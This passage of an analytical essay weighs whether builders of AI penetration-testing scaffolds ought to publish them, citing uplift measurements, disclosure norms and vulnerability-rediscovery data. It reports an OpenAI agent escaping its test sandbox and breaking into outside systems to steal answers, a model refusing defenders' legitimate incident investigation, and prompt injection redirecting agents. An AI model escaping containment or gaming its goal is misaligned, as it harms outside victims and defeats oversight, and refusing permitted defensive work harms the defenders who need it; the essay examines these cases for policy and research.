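Happe and colleagues put the improvement at 16 to 25 times. The figures in the table give about 17 times for Gemini and 41 times for Claude. None of these ratios measures the effect of the model alone, since the code changed as well. The rates also varied widely between runs, and there were only five runs per model.

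Counting accounts probably exaggerates the progress too, because an intruder who takes over a domain controller, the server that manages a network's accounts, can copy many users' credentials at once. Counting domains is more informative. Both newer models took over at least one of the network's three domains in every run, and all three in three of the five runs. In 2025 the agent had taken over only five different accounts across all six runs.

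Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, provide a cleaner test, because they changed the model and kept the same scaffold. They ran OpenAI's Codex on 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications. It broke into an average of 67.3 per cent of them with GPT-5, 79.8 per cent with GPT-5.2 and 92.3 per cent with GPT-5.5. They also raised the spending limit for each newer model, but this doesn't explain most of the gain. GPT-5's limit was 75 cents per application, and it broke into 70 of them. GPT-5.5 broke into 89 for no more than 75 cents each. The applications are public, though, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

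Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar trend on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Given 10 million tokens each (the small pieces of text that models process), GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent and required no technical skill. Someone with a published scaffold can therefore get more out of it by waiting for a better model or by spending more.

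A builder who publishes a scaffold after finding that it does little harm has tested it only with the models available at the time. A later model may make the scaffold more capable, but it also improves competing scaffolds, including general ones like Codex that nobody designed for hacking. Attackers may therefore become much more dangerous after a release without the release being the cause.

Happe and Cito make a version of this argument to defend publishing Cochise. They argue that the scaffold is so small that its offensive capability comes from the underlying models. They also argue that the code should mainly benefit researchers and defenders, because attackers usually use ready-made tools instead of building their own. The first argument is persuasive for 600 lines of code. The second is weaker, because a published scaffold is itself a ready-made tool, and attackers have used HexStrike,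 Strix and Hermes.

Other developers can improve on a published scaffold as well. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) describes a system designed to overcome Cochise's reported weaknesses. It abandons fruitless lines of attack after a time limit and keeps a lasting map of the network so information isn't lost between planning and execution. Shevlane and Dafoe warned about this kind of improvement in 2020. Some people had dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because its text was hard to steer, but later models soon began to fix that. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging the family of methods a publication is likely to lead to, as well as the weaknesses of the first version.

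### Unpredictable behaviour, impact and users

Happe and colleagues argue that agents differ from older attack tools because three things about them are "indeterminate", meaning nobody can determine them in advance.

Given the same target and settings, Metasploit does mostly the same thing every time, but an agent may not. When Dhakal and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5 twice on their 104 challenges, it solved 70 in each run but only 59 in both. An agent's explanation of its actions may also be one the model made up afterwards. A reviewer therefore can't predict everything an agent will do from its code and a few trial runs.

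The author of an exploit knows which product it attacks and can warn the vendor, but an agent receives a goal and a collection of tools, so its author has no particular vendor to warn. Happe and colleagues compare building an agent to teaching students penetration testing. An agent may also reach systems its user never intended it to, for example if hidden instructions in a web page redirect it (prompt injection). In July 2026, an OpenAI agent taking a hacking test escaped its isolated environment and broke into outside systems to steal the answers.

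**Users.** Older tools required training, and the training usually included some professional ethics. Someone can now direct an agent in plain language without either.

Each of these has precedents. A fuzzer, which feeds random input to a program until it crashes, is unpredictable, but it only produces a list of crashes. A network scanner can do serious damage in a power plant, but few people can connect one there. Metasploit made exploits widely available, but its users chose from a fixed set and picked the targets. Happe and colleagues argue that limits in two of the areas made up for the lack of limits in the third in each case. They think agents are the first attack tools to lack limits in all three.

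The limits on attackers have not entirely disappeared. In the known attacks on governments, people still picked the victims, and the most successful attackers did a lot of engineering. Unpredictable behaviour can also hurt the attacker, as when Hermes put its operator's keys and target lists on an open file server. The open-ended impact matters most for disclosure, because it leaves no clear party to notify, and coordinated disclosure can't begin without one.

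Happe and colleagues also question whether a builder can make a scaffold safe before releasing it. They imagine a builder who adds the best available safeguards, and a user who years later connects a new model that can get around them. They argue that blaming the builder for something nobody could have foreseen would be unfair. That is reasonable as a general principle, but after the model improvements of 2025 and 2026, a builder can hardly call stronger models unforeseeable.

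Some safeguards still work when the model is replaced. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* recommends using ordinary code, outside the model's control, to check every action that would change the target system. A more capable model can't remove such a check just by ignoring its instructions. But a person with the source code can delete it, so it protects against accidents much better than against misuse.

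### Where the comparison holds

A scaffold aimed at one product is close to an ordinary exploit. Suppose a researcher builds an agent that reliably breaks into one brand of email server, using prompts and tools written for that server. The vendor can study how the agent gets in and patch the flaws. The researcher can wait for the patch before publishing, and the usual disclosure deadlines make sense. But the agent will still be useful to attackers if its methods also work on other servers, so the researcher should check for that before relying on the patch.

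The same goes for flaws that a general scaffold finds. Happe and colleagues hold that a finder has the same duties to the vendor whether a person or a model discovered the flaw. Even after reporting all of those flaws in the normal way, a builder still has to decide what to do with the scaffold.

A scaffold can also have flaws of its own. If its control panel shows passwords to any visitor, the builder is the vendor and can release a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly point out that when a defect in a technology causes an accident, its developers can repair the technology itself, and can delay publication until they have. Prompt injection fits this pattern less well, because it exploits the way models treat text, and the builder of a scaffold can only limit the damage.

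The companies that run AI models come closest to being a vendor for scaffolds in general. If a scaffold uses a hosted model, the provider can watch for misuse, refuse certain requests and close accounts. It can also change its safeguards for all customers at once. PHP's developers could not do this, because the people who ran each server had to install the fix. A builder who discovers that certain prompts get a hosted model to attack real networks can therefore usefully report this to the provider.

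The provider can't repair the victims' networks, though. If it blocks an attacker, the attacker can take the same scaffold to another model, as the lone operator did with Hermes and DeepSeek. The provider also strengthens published scaffolds whenever it releases a better model, while a software vendor doesn't normally strengthen old exploits.

Safeguards can also block defenders. After the OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company's staff wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate. According to Happe and colleagues, Opus refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, and Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model. A stricter model may refuse to do honest users' work, a problem that software patches usually don't cause.

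Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have no vendor in this sense. Their developers often train them to refuse harmful requests, but users can remove that training, and the developer can't restore it in copies that people already have. The largest models still need expensive hardware, which limits who can run them, but that limit is becoming less useful. Happe and colleagues cite recent work in which small models performed competitively on hacking tasks.

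### Faster AI development

A scaffold can do harm without anyone misusing it. One that helps with programming or research may speed up AI development and leave less time to prepare for more powerful systems. Shevlane and Dafoe leave such effects out of their framework, and a disclosure deadline does not address them.

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano addressed this worry in a 2023 forum post, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He argued that sharing information about the abilities and limits of language model agents reduces the risk from powerful AI, even if it also attracts investment. He meant test tasks, results, and details of an agent's design that are hard to separate from the results. He was mainly concerned about AI systems escaping human control, not about criminals using them.

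One of Christiano's reasons was that agents built from language models seemed unusually safe. They work through steps that people can read, and a good scaffold lets a weaker model do a given job. He expected weaker models to be less likely to deceive their developers.

Another reason was that working on agents early uses up the easy improvements. If companies spend billions on models and very little on agents, someone will eventually notice how much better agents could be, and AI will improve suddenly. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later. He also thought a day of preparation would be worth about twice as much later, when researchers could study more dangerous systems directly. The half day gained later would then be worth about as much as the day lost now, so he considered faster progress on agents roughly neutral.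 He didn't recommend it as a way to improve safety.

His strongest reason was that people prepare badly when they underestimate what AI can do. Developers skimp on security, and governments react late. He estimated that the benefit of sharing information about AI's abilities was 5 to 10 times the harm from the resulting acceleration, but admitted that this was a wild guess.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, agreed in the comments that sharing such information was probably good, but rejected the claim that better agents are good for safety. He expected companies to train models directly on long, complicated tasks, which would make agents hard to inspect and elaborate scaffolds unimportant. He also doubted that dividing tasks among sub-agents helped at all. Another commenter pointed to Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, whose developers had shown that removing parts of its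 scaffold made it worse. Christiano replied that models already gained a great deal from reasoning in writing and using tools, and offered to bet that these gains would grow.

Christiano and Habryka were both partly right. Tool-using agents are now common, as Christiano expected. But much of the improvement has come from the models, and a general scaffold like Codex can do work that once seemed to require a specialised one, which is closer to what Habryka predicted. Christiano had also thought that agents might become as useful as people before they seriously gamed their goals. The OpenAI agent that broke into other systems to steal the answers to a test was clearly gaming its goal, and people's ability to read its commands did not prevent it.

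The timing argument has also weakened. It depended on a shortage of investment in agents, and large AI companies now develop and sell them. Christiano noted that extra work gains less time later if a field already gets a lot of investment. He also assumed that time would be more valuable once AI was more powerful. AI is much more powerful now than it was in 2023, so that assumption also counts against speeding things up now.

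His case for sharing information about capabilities has held up better. RAND's first study would have reassured anyone worried about novice hackers, but its retest with newer models showed that the reassurance was out of date. Defenders needed to know that, and RAND could tell them by publishing the results, without giving anyone a new attack tool.

Another commenter on the 2023 post suggested asking what people would try anyway, giving the example of ChaosGPT, an agent whose user had told it to destroy humanity. Testing something similar under controlled conditions is sensible if people are about to build it regardless, but building a better version that nobody else would have tried is much harder to justify. How easily a scaffold can be justified depends partly on how much it adds to what a plain agent can already do with the same model.

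## Measuring what a scaffold adds to the model

A builder can measure what a scaffold adds by running the same model on the same tasks twice, once in the scaffold and once in a plain loop that does little more than run the model's tool calls and return the results. The difference between the two success rates is the scaffold's uplift with that model. If the model breaks into 40 of 100 practice systems in the plain loop and 70 in the scaffold, the uplift is 30 percentage points. A builder who tested only the scaffold might attribute all 70 break-ins to it.

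### Setting up the comparison

To measure what a scaffold adds, a comparison must change only the scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, swaps scaffolds while keeping the tasks, model version, context window and time limit the same. It also counts a scaffold's extra model calls, such as those that summarise old messages, towards the agent's budget. Otherwise, a scaffold that calls the model five times before each action would get more computation than its budget allows.

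A builder can follow these steps:

1. Choose at least a hundred tasks that resemble the harm the scaffold might do. Keep some private, so that no model has seen them in training.
2. Give the plain loop the same tools, time limit and spending limit as the scaffold.
3. Test at least two models, one of them open-weight. The open-weight results show what attackers could still do if every provider closed their accounts.
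4. Run each combination at least three times, and restore the practice systems after every run.
5. Remove the scaffold's components one at a time and test it again.
6. Report the success rate, the cost and the spread between runs.

Restoring the systems matters because Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use the progress another had made on the same target. Internet access can also spoil a test. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) had to discard early runs on programming tasks because DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published solution in 71 per cent of attempts.

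Agents are also inconsistent. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses on tasks that involve repairing a real program. Rerunning the same setup typically changed the outcome on 13 per cent of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did switching harnesses. Switching models changed 26 per cent. They calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference between two harnesses only about half the time, while a test with 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference four times in five.

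### A worked example

Suppose a penetration-testing scaffold has a planner, a memory and a checker that confirms each break-in. Its builder tests it on 100 practice systems, three times with each of two models. The invented figures below show the average number of break-ins across the three runs, with the lowest and highest counts in brackets.

| Setup | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
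| Plain loop | 20 (17–23) | 40 (37–43) |
| Full scaffold | 26 (22–29) | 70 (67–74) |
| **Uplift** | **6** | **30** |
| Scaffold without planner | 25 | 66 |
| Scaffold without memory | 21 | 45 |
| Scaffold without checker | 26 | 69 |
| Cost per break-in, plain loop | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| Cost per break-in, full scaffold | $1.50 | $3.00 |

The open-weight model's scores with the scaffold overlap with its scores in the plain loop, so the 6-point uplift may be due to chance. The hosted model's worst run with the scaffold scores far higher than its best run in the plain loop.

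To see whether the scaffold and the model reinforce each other, the builder subtracts the weaker model's uplift from the hosted model's: (70 − 40) − (26 − 20) = 24 points. If the scaffold had added only 6 points to the hosted model, as it did to the weaker one, the hosted model would have scored 46 instead of 70. The other 24 points come from the combination. A negative result would suggest that the scaffold mainly makes up for weaknesses that the hosted model doesn't have.

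The memory accounts for most of the uplift, since removing it lowers the score by 25 points with the hosted model. Removing the planner or the checker changes the score by no more than the spread between runs. Removing one component at a time can give misleading results, though. If the planner and the memory both kept a list of stolen passwords, removing only one might change nothing, so the builder should also try removing them together.

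With the hosted model, the scaffold helps an attacker a lot if they want to break into one particular organisation, because it raises the chance of success from 40 to 70 per cent. It doesn't help an attacker who will accept any victim, since each break-in costs $3 with or without it.

The scaffold adds only 6 points to the current open-weight model but 30 to the stronger hosted model, mostly through its memory. Open-weight models will improve, so the hosted model's result is a better guide to how much the scaffold could eventually help attackers.

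### Which components matter

Tests that remove parts of a scaffold have given mixed results. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools in one test and its shell, which runs commands, in another. In both tests, the number of the 45 hard tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one. A capable model can apparently manage with the remaining tools.

Adding components can even lower an agent's performance. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 hacking challenges in each of two runs. When Dhakal and colleagues gave it detailed security instructions, it solved 64 and 58. With a second set of instructions, it solved 60 and 68. Both versions also cost more. A builder who thinks the prompts are a scaffold's most dangerous part should therefore test that before withholding them.

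*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) is more favourable to scaffold components. It reports removal tests that support interactive tools, memory, filtering the agent's actions and dividing work among agents. The tests used agents built for capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden text. The two agents with comparable scores solved only 13.5 and 19.0 per cent of their challenges, so they had much more room to improve than Claude Opus 5 did.

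Small technical details of a harness can greatly affect a model's results. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, compared 22 pairings of models and harnesses on three sets of tasks and read many of the logs. The harness OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating a failed action, which ended 55 runs. In 48 of them, the model Kimi K3 kept leaving out a required part of a file edit. The harness PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs hung on a command that never finished.

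### Comparisons on software and office tasks

Elaborate scaffolds are not reliably better than simple ones. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compares the two commercial products with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds on long tasks. METR repeatedly resampled its results to see how often each product came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a very simple loop in 50.7 per cent of the resamples, about what chance would produce. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5 per cent.

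Other researchers have found large differences between scaffolds running the same model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published scores on software repair, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives an example with a newer model. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) tests agents on long workflows in several languages.

| Source | Model | Lower score | Higher score | Difference |
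|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | GPT-4o | SWE-agent, 23.2% | Agentless, 38.8% | 15.6 points |
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | Claude Opus 4.5 | SEAL, 45.9% | Claude Code, 55.4% | 9.5 points |
| *PolyWorkBench* | Claude Opus 4.8 | Codex, 69.8% | Claude Code, 92.3% | 22.5 points |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | PI, 30.2% | OpenHands, 57.1% | 27.0 points |
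| Liu and Han | Claude Opus 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent, 93.1% | Claude Code, 95.1% | 2.0 points |

The last difference is small partly because Claude Opus 5.5 solved nearly everything. But the results were also close on the 45 hardest tasks, where it solved between 36 and 38 in all three harnesses. The type of task probably matters too. An agent repairing a program can run the program's tests and correct itself in any harness, whereas the terminal tasks that Li and colleagues used can run for hours, so a hung command or an early stop is more likely to ruin the result.

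Li and colleagues also scored only one run per task, so their smaller differences could be due to chance. On the 63 terminal tasks, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 36 to 31 in OpenHands but lost by 19 to 38 in PI. The five-task lead may be noise, but the 19-task deficit is hard to dismiss. Liu and Han likewise found that OpenCode was the worst of their three harnesses for one model and the best for another. A builder therefore can't measure a scaffold's uplift with one model and assume it holds for others.

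### Comparisons on hacking tasks

Dhakal and colleagues also compared plain Codex with published scores for two scaffolds designed to attack web applications. With GPT-5, MAPTA solved 76.9 per cent of the challenges and Codex averaged 67.3 per cent, an uplift of 9.6 points. With GPT-5.2, PentestGPT V2 solved 85.0 per cent and Codex 79.8 per cent, an uplift of 5.2 points.

Codex closed both gaps when given two attempts at each challenge, solving 77.9 per cent with GPT-5 and 88.5 per cent with GPT-5.2 in at least one attempt. MAPTA was cheaper, at 21 cents per challenge against 27 cents for one Codex attempt. For an attacker who can retry, these specialised scaffolds mostly save money. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) similarly finds that, on easy challenges, most single-agent scaffolds do about as well as the best multi-agent ones.

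*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) found a clearer advantage for a specialised scaffold, ARTEMIS. On a real network, it did significantly better than existing scaffolds, including Codex with the same GPT-5 model. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once and kept going for 16 hours, of which the researchers counted the first ten, while the other scaffolds stopped earlier. A large network has far more places to look for vulnerabilities than a single web application, so persistence and division of labour plausibly helped more there. But part of the advantage may come simply from not stopping, which a builder could test by making the plain loop restart whenever it stops early.

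### The retests of Claude Mythos Preview's findings

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit serious software flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations. Fort, whose company AISLE builds a system around such models, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the system matters more than the model. Fort showed eight small or cheap models the faulty section of the FreeBSD operating system, with some context about how it worked. All eight found the flaw, which Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. Only one recovered the full reasoning behind a subtler flaw in OpenBSD. When Fort tested six models on the repaired FreeBSD code, only one recognised in all three attempts that it was safe.

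Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) objected that finding the right section is the hard part. Semgrep, which also sells security tools, gave five models whole files with a simple prompt, eight times each, and none reliably found either flaw. GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw in two of eight attempts when given the whole file, and in every attempt when given only the faulty section.

In *System Over Model*, Fort then tried a simple scanner that reads whole files. One model call writes a security briefing on the file, another looks for flaws, and later calls try to reject false alarms. With GPT-5.4, the scanner found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts. Compared with Semgrep's two in eight, this suggests that even a simple scaffold can help a lot. But there were few attempts, the two companies scored them differently, and Fort had tuned the scanner's prompts for this general type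 of flaw.

Fort's scanner also shows why counting only successes is misleading. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran it on about 50 files with two open-weight models. A model found the flaw, but the report was hard to find among the false positives until clearbluejar changed the scanner. Fort's test on repaired code had checked only whether the scanner still reported that flaw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* adds that the scanner had rediscovered the easier FreeBSD flaw but not the OpenBSD one.

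None of these tests put Mythos in a plain loop. When Semgrep later tested it, the model was available only inside Anthropic's own security harness, so Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) could not separate the model's effect from the harness's. Mythos found just 20 of 144 known flaws of one type, which let a user open other people's records. On the same benchmark, the share of flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses, one of them Semgrep's product. Fort is therefore right that scaffolds can matter a great deal for finding flaws, but wrong to conclude from the earlier tests that scaffolds matter more than the model.

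### Uplift for different users

A scaffold's uplift also depends on who uses it. A built-in attack plan may help a novice who doesn't know where to start, but add little for an expert who would have typed much the same plan into a plain agent.

Most studies with human participants compare people who have AI with people who don't, which measures the model and the scaffold together. RAND's first study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), tested 157 people, half of whom could use AI. On the easiest series of hacking challenges, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Most results were not statistically significant. AI helped novices most on the first questions, perhaps by giving them basic skills or the motivation to continue.

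A contest in November 2025 also suggested that AI helps less skilled people more. Hack The Box, which organised it, compared 1,337 human-only teams with 156 teams that used AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5 per cent. But the ratio has to shrink as human-only teams approach a perfect score, and the teams with AI may also have differed in skill or preparation.

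To measure what the scaffold adds, researchers would randomly give half the novices the scaffold and the other half a plain agent with the same model, then do the same with experts. Each group would attempt the same challenges with the same time limit. Subtracting the experts' uplift from the novices' would show whether the scaffold helps novices more.

Such a study needs many people. If 20 per cent of novices succeeded with a plain agent and 38 per cent with the scaffold, the researchers would need about 100 people in each group to detect the difference four times in five. The four groups would need about 400 people in total, and showing that the two uplifts differ would take even more. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends recording each participant's background, and warns that ethics review, experiments and analysis can take weeks to months.

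Few builders can do this alone, but they can run an easier test. Sperisen and colleagues gave Claude Code simple instructions with no real security knowledge. A builder can run the plain loop and the scaffold with instructions like these, then again with instructions written by an expert. If the simple instructions worsen the plain loop's results much more than the scaffold's, the scaffold is probably supplying expertise that the novice lacks. This test won't show whether novices can install the scaffold or will give up halfway, so it also helps to watch a few of them try.

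A scaffold may add less as models improve. Anthropic reports that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. If a novice can do that with a plain agent, a scaffold can't lower the skill requirement much further.

### Common errors, and when to measure again

A weak baseline exaggerates what a scaffold adds. Dhakal and colleagues tried three plain agents with GPT-5 and chose Codex as the baseline because it did best. Had they chosen PI, which averaged 50 per cent, MAPTA's uplift would have been 26.9 points instead of 9.6. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) attributes part of PentestGPT V2's gains over older scaffolds to better tool connections. A builder should therefore compare a new scaffold with the strongest free general agent as well as the plain loop,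 since attackers can already download that agent.

Tasks can be too easy or too hard to reveal uplift. Plain Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 92.3 per cent of the web challenges, so no scaffold could have added more than 7.7 points. In RAND's study, almost nobody completed the harder challenges with or without AI, so the uplift was near zero. Tasks that the plain loop solves 20 to 80 per cent of the time leave room for a difference in either direction. Sperisen and colleagues also recommend adding active defenders, because current agents can solve so many undefended practice challenges.

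A budget that is too small can hide uplift, especially if a scaffold uses part of it for planning before it acts. Evaluators can address this by raising the limit for both setups until neither improves. When METR raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, its result barely changed, so the original budget probably hadn't limited its performance.

Even a careful measurement goes out of date, as RAND's retest and Cochise's gains with newer models showed. RAND published the retest only four weeks after the original study, and running the models cost less than $20 in total. Semgrep writes that its results "age in weeks".

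A builder should repeat the measurement shortly before any release and whenever a clearly stronger hosted or open-weight model appears. The builder should also repeat it after major changes to the scaffold or to the best free agent, and after large price cuts, which let attackers afford more attempts. A small set of private tasks is enough for a first check, followed by the full test if the uplift seems to have changed.

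## Estimating how soon others would have it, and whom withholding delays

A scaffold's uplift matters only until other people have something as good. Withholding the scaffold delays some people longer than others. A state-backed hacking team might build a substitute in weeks, while the IT department of a small hospital might never manage it. Nobody has measured these delays for attack scaffolds. The closest evidence is counts of how often two people find the same software flaw, and cases in which outsiders rebuilt software without its code.

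### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla's test for disclosing a flaw depends on p, the chance that attackers would find it anyway. Andy Ozment made an early estimate by counting how often Microsoft credited more than one finder for a flaw between 2002 and 2004, and got just under 8 per cent. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris 2017), which reports this figure, was one of two papers that year that tried to improve on his estimate.

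The other came from RAND. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private research group, code-named BUSBY, had collected between 2002 and 2016. More than half of the underlying flaws were still secret, so the study could check how many of the rest others had found and made public.

Ablon and Bogart imagined an organisation that keeps a stock of secret flaws and regularly discards those that have become public. It would discard a median of 5.76 per cent of the stock each time if it did this once a year, and 0.87 per cent if it did this every 90 days. Over the whole 14 years, other people found and published about 40 per cent of the flaws.

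Herr and colleagues used data from software projects' bug trackers and limited it almost entirely to flaws of high or critical severity. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two independent parties had reported it.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
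| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

In both Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

These figures are corrected from the paper's original version, which put rediscovery at 15 to 20 per cent a year, according to Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*. Within weeks, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes. The revised paper explains that many of Chrome's "duplicates" came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Herr and colleagues checked the Chrome duplicates by hand, and the rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points. They also dropped a calculation suggesting that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government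 might explain up to a third of the zero-days detected each year.

### Why the two studies disagree

BUSBY's researchers had turned their flaws into exploits, which suggests they picked useful ones. A bug tracker contains every serious flaw anyone reported, including some that would be hard to exploit. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers also look for different flaws than public bug hunters do, and use different methods. Automatic testing, for instance, tends to find different flaws than a person reading code does.

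Herr and colleagues dispute RAND's low figures, especially the one for 90 days. In their data, the rediscovery rate after three months was 9.5 per cent for Chrome and 20.2 per cent for Android. They point out that only 127 of RAND's exploits had complete dates, or about nine per year of the study, and that outsiders can't check the data because BUSBY's records are secret. About 60 per cent of the flaws in RAND's data were in closed-source software, while all of those in Herr and colleagues' data were in open-source projects.

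The real gap is probably smaller than the difference between the headline figures. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that a secret flaw lasts 6.9 years on average before an outsider finds it, and that a constant risk of discovery fits the data well. That implies outsiders find about 13.5 per cent of the remaining flaws each year (1 − e^(−1/6.9)), which is close to the 12.7 per cent in the other study. The 5.76 per cent figure is a median, so a few years with many discoveries hardly affect it. The two RAND calculations also used different subsets of the exploits, which may explain part of the difference.

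Neither study counts attackers who find a flaw and tell nobody. Herr and colleagues' data also miss rediscoveries made after a patch appears, because there is then little reason to report them. Even public rediscoveries can go unrecorded. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, after it had been in the code for years, but the project's records credit only one of them. On the other hand, researchers often look where a colleague has just found something, so some reports counted as independent weren't fully so.

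In the earlier example of Rescorla's test, p had to exceed 20 per cent for disclosure to be worthwhile. Over one year, only Android's rate exceeds that. But if nobody discloses the flaw, attackers have much longer than a year to find it, and RAND's 40 per cent over 14 years is twice that threshold. The case for disclosure is therefore stronger for software that people will use for a long time.

All of these figures date from before language models could find flaws. The Linux kernel's maintainers now see several people report the same bug on the same day, so current rates are probably higher, at least for popular code.

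The figures are also a poor guide to scaffolds because a second finder has to find exactly the same flaw, whereas someone who wants an attack scaffold can use any that works well enough.

### Open copies of AlphaEvolve

On 14 May 2025, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced an agent of the same name that improves computer programs by trial and selection. The scaffold writes a prompt containing earlier programs, and Google's Gemini models suggest changes. Automatic tests run and score each new program, and a database stores the results and chooses which programs go into later prompts. Google had used the agent to recover an average of 0.7 per cent of its worldwide computing resources through better scheduling. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, fewer than a method from 1969 needed.

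Google DeepMind described the design but did not release the code. The next day, a developer created a repository for an open version, OpenEvolve, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects. On 20 May, six days after the announcement, the developer introduced the working system in *OpenEvolve* (2025).

The copies are easiest to compare with the original on a geometry puzzle that several of them attempted. The goal is to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

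| Date | Program or record | Sum of the radii |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Best known result before AlphaEvolve | 2.634 |
| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 2.63586 |
| May 2025 | OpenEvolve | 2.634 |
| September 2025 | ShinkaEvolve | 2.63598 |

*ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes another system of the same kind, gives the 2012 record and the precise scores for AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. To three decimal places, OpenEvolve's score equals the 2012 record of 2.634, so at that precision it reproduced none of AlphaEvolve's improvement. OpenEvolve's developer described its score as matching AlphaEvolve's, since the two differ by less than a tenth of a per cent. The developer also had to intervene when progress stalled, starting a second phase with new settings and a prompt that suggested optimisation techniques.

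ShinkaEvolve, from the company Sakana AI, overtook AlphaEvolve about four months after the announcement. According to *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), it did so after testing fewer than 150 programs, where earlier systems typically needed thousands. ShinkaEvolve's check for overlaps is slightly looser, allowing errors of up to one ten-millionth, but this does not explain its lead of about 0.00012. Shrinking all 26 circles to remove such errors would lower the total by at most 0.0000026.

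Secrecy was part of the reason people built these systems. Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* lists the fact that existing systems were closed source among the problems it was meant to solve. *GigaEvo* (2025), by a team in Moscow, notes that Google's paper left many design choices unspecified, and presents an open version partly to test whether others could reproduce the results. The missing details mattered somewhat. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its full open system beat AlphaEvolve's score on a 32-circle version of the puzzle, while a version with naive evolution did not.

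However, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) suggests that the withheld code was not the most valuable part. It compared elaborate systems of this type with two very simple ones and found that, on mathematical problems, both kinds performed about equally well when they searched the same range of possible solutions. Choosing that range well mattered much more than the search method, and expert knowledge in the prompts made the search more efficient. OpenEvolve's breakthrough likewise followed a hint in the prompt. A builder who withholds the code but publishes well-chosen prompts and problem descriptions may therefore release the more useful part.

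The copies have not matched all of AlphaEvolve's results. *ResearchEVO* (2026), which describes a later open system, acknowledges that its case studies fall short of AlphaEvolve's matrix result and its use in Google's data centres. An outsider could copy the scaffold in days, but *ResearchEVO* adds that only a few industrial laboratories have the computing power to reproduce AlphaEvolve's results.

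People who relied on Google's own version waited much longer. Google DeepMind planned early access for selected academics, but Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), of Google Cloud, did not announce a private preview for customers until 9 December, nearly seven months after the first announcement. General availability followed in July 2026. Anyone able to install and run an open copy could start in May 2025, so the delay mainly affected people who couldn't.

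AlphaEvolve is not an attack tool, and Google had commercial reasons to keep it private. Its tasks also come with automatic scores, so someone building a copy can check whether it works. Someone building an attack scaffold can similarly check whether it gets into practice networks.

### Leaks and reconstructed programs

Withholding the code also fails if the code leaks. In 2026 the source code of Claude Code leaked and spread. Leaked code gives outsiders the original, at least until the developer releases a newer version, whereas a copy like OpenEvolve only approximates it. Anthropic's customers already had the finished program, so the leak gave outsiders no new agent to run, only code they could read, learn from and change. If a builder had never distributed its scaffold in any form, a leak would give outsiders the agent as well.

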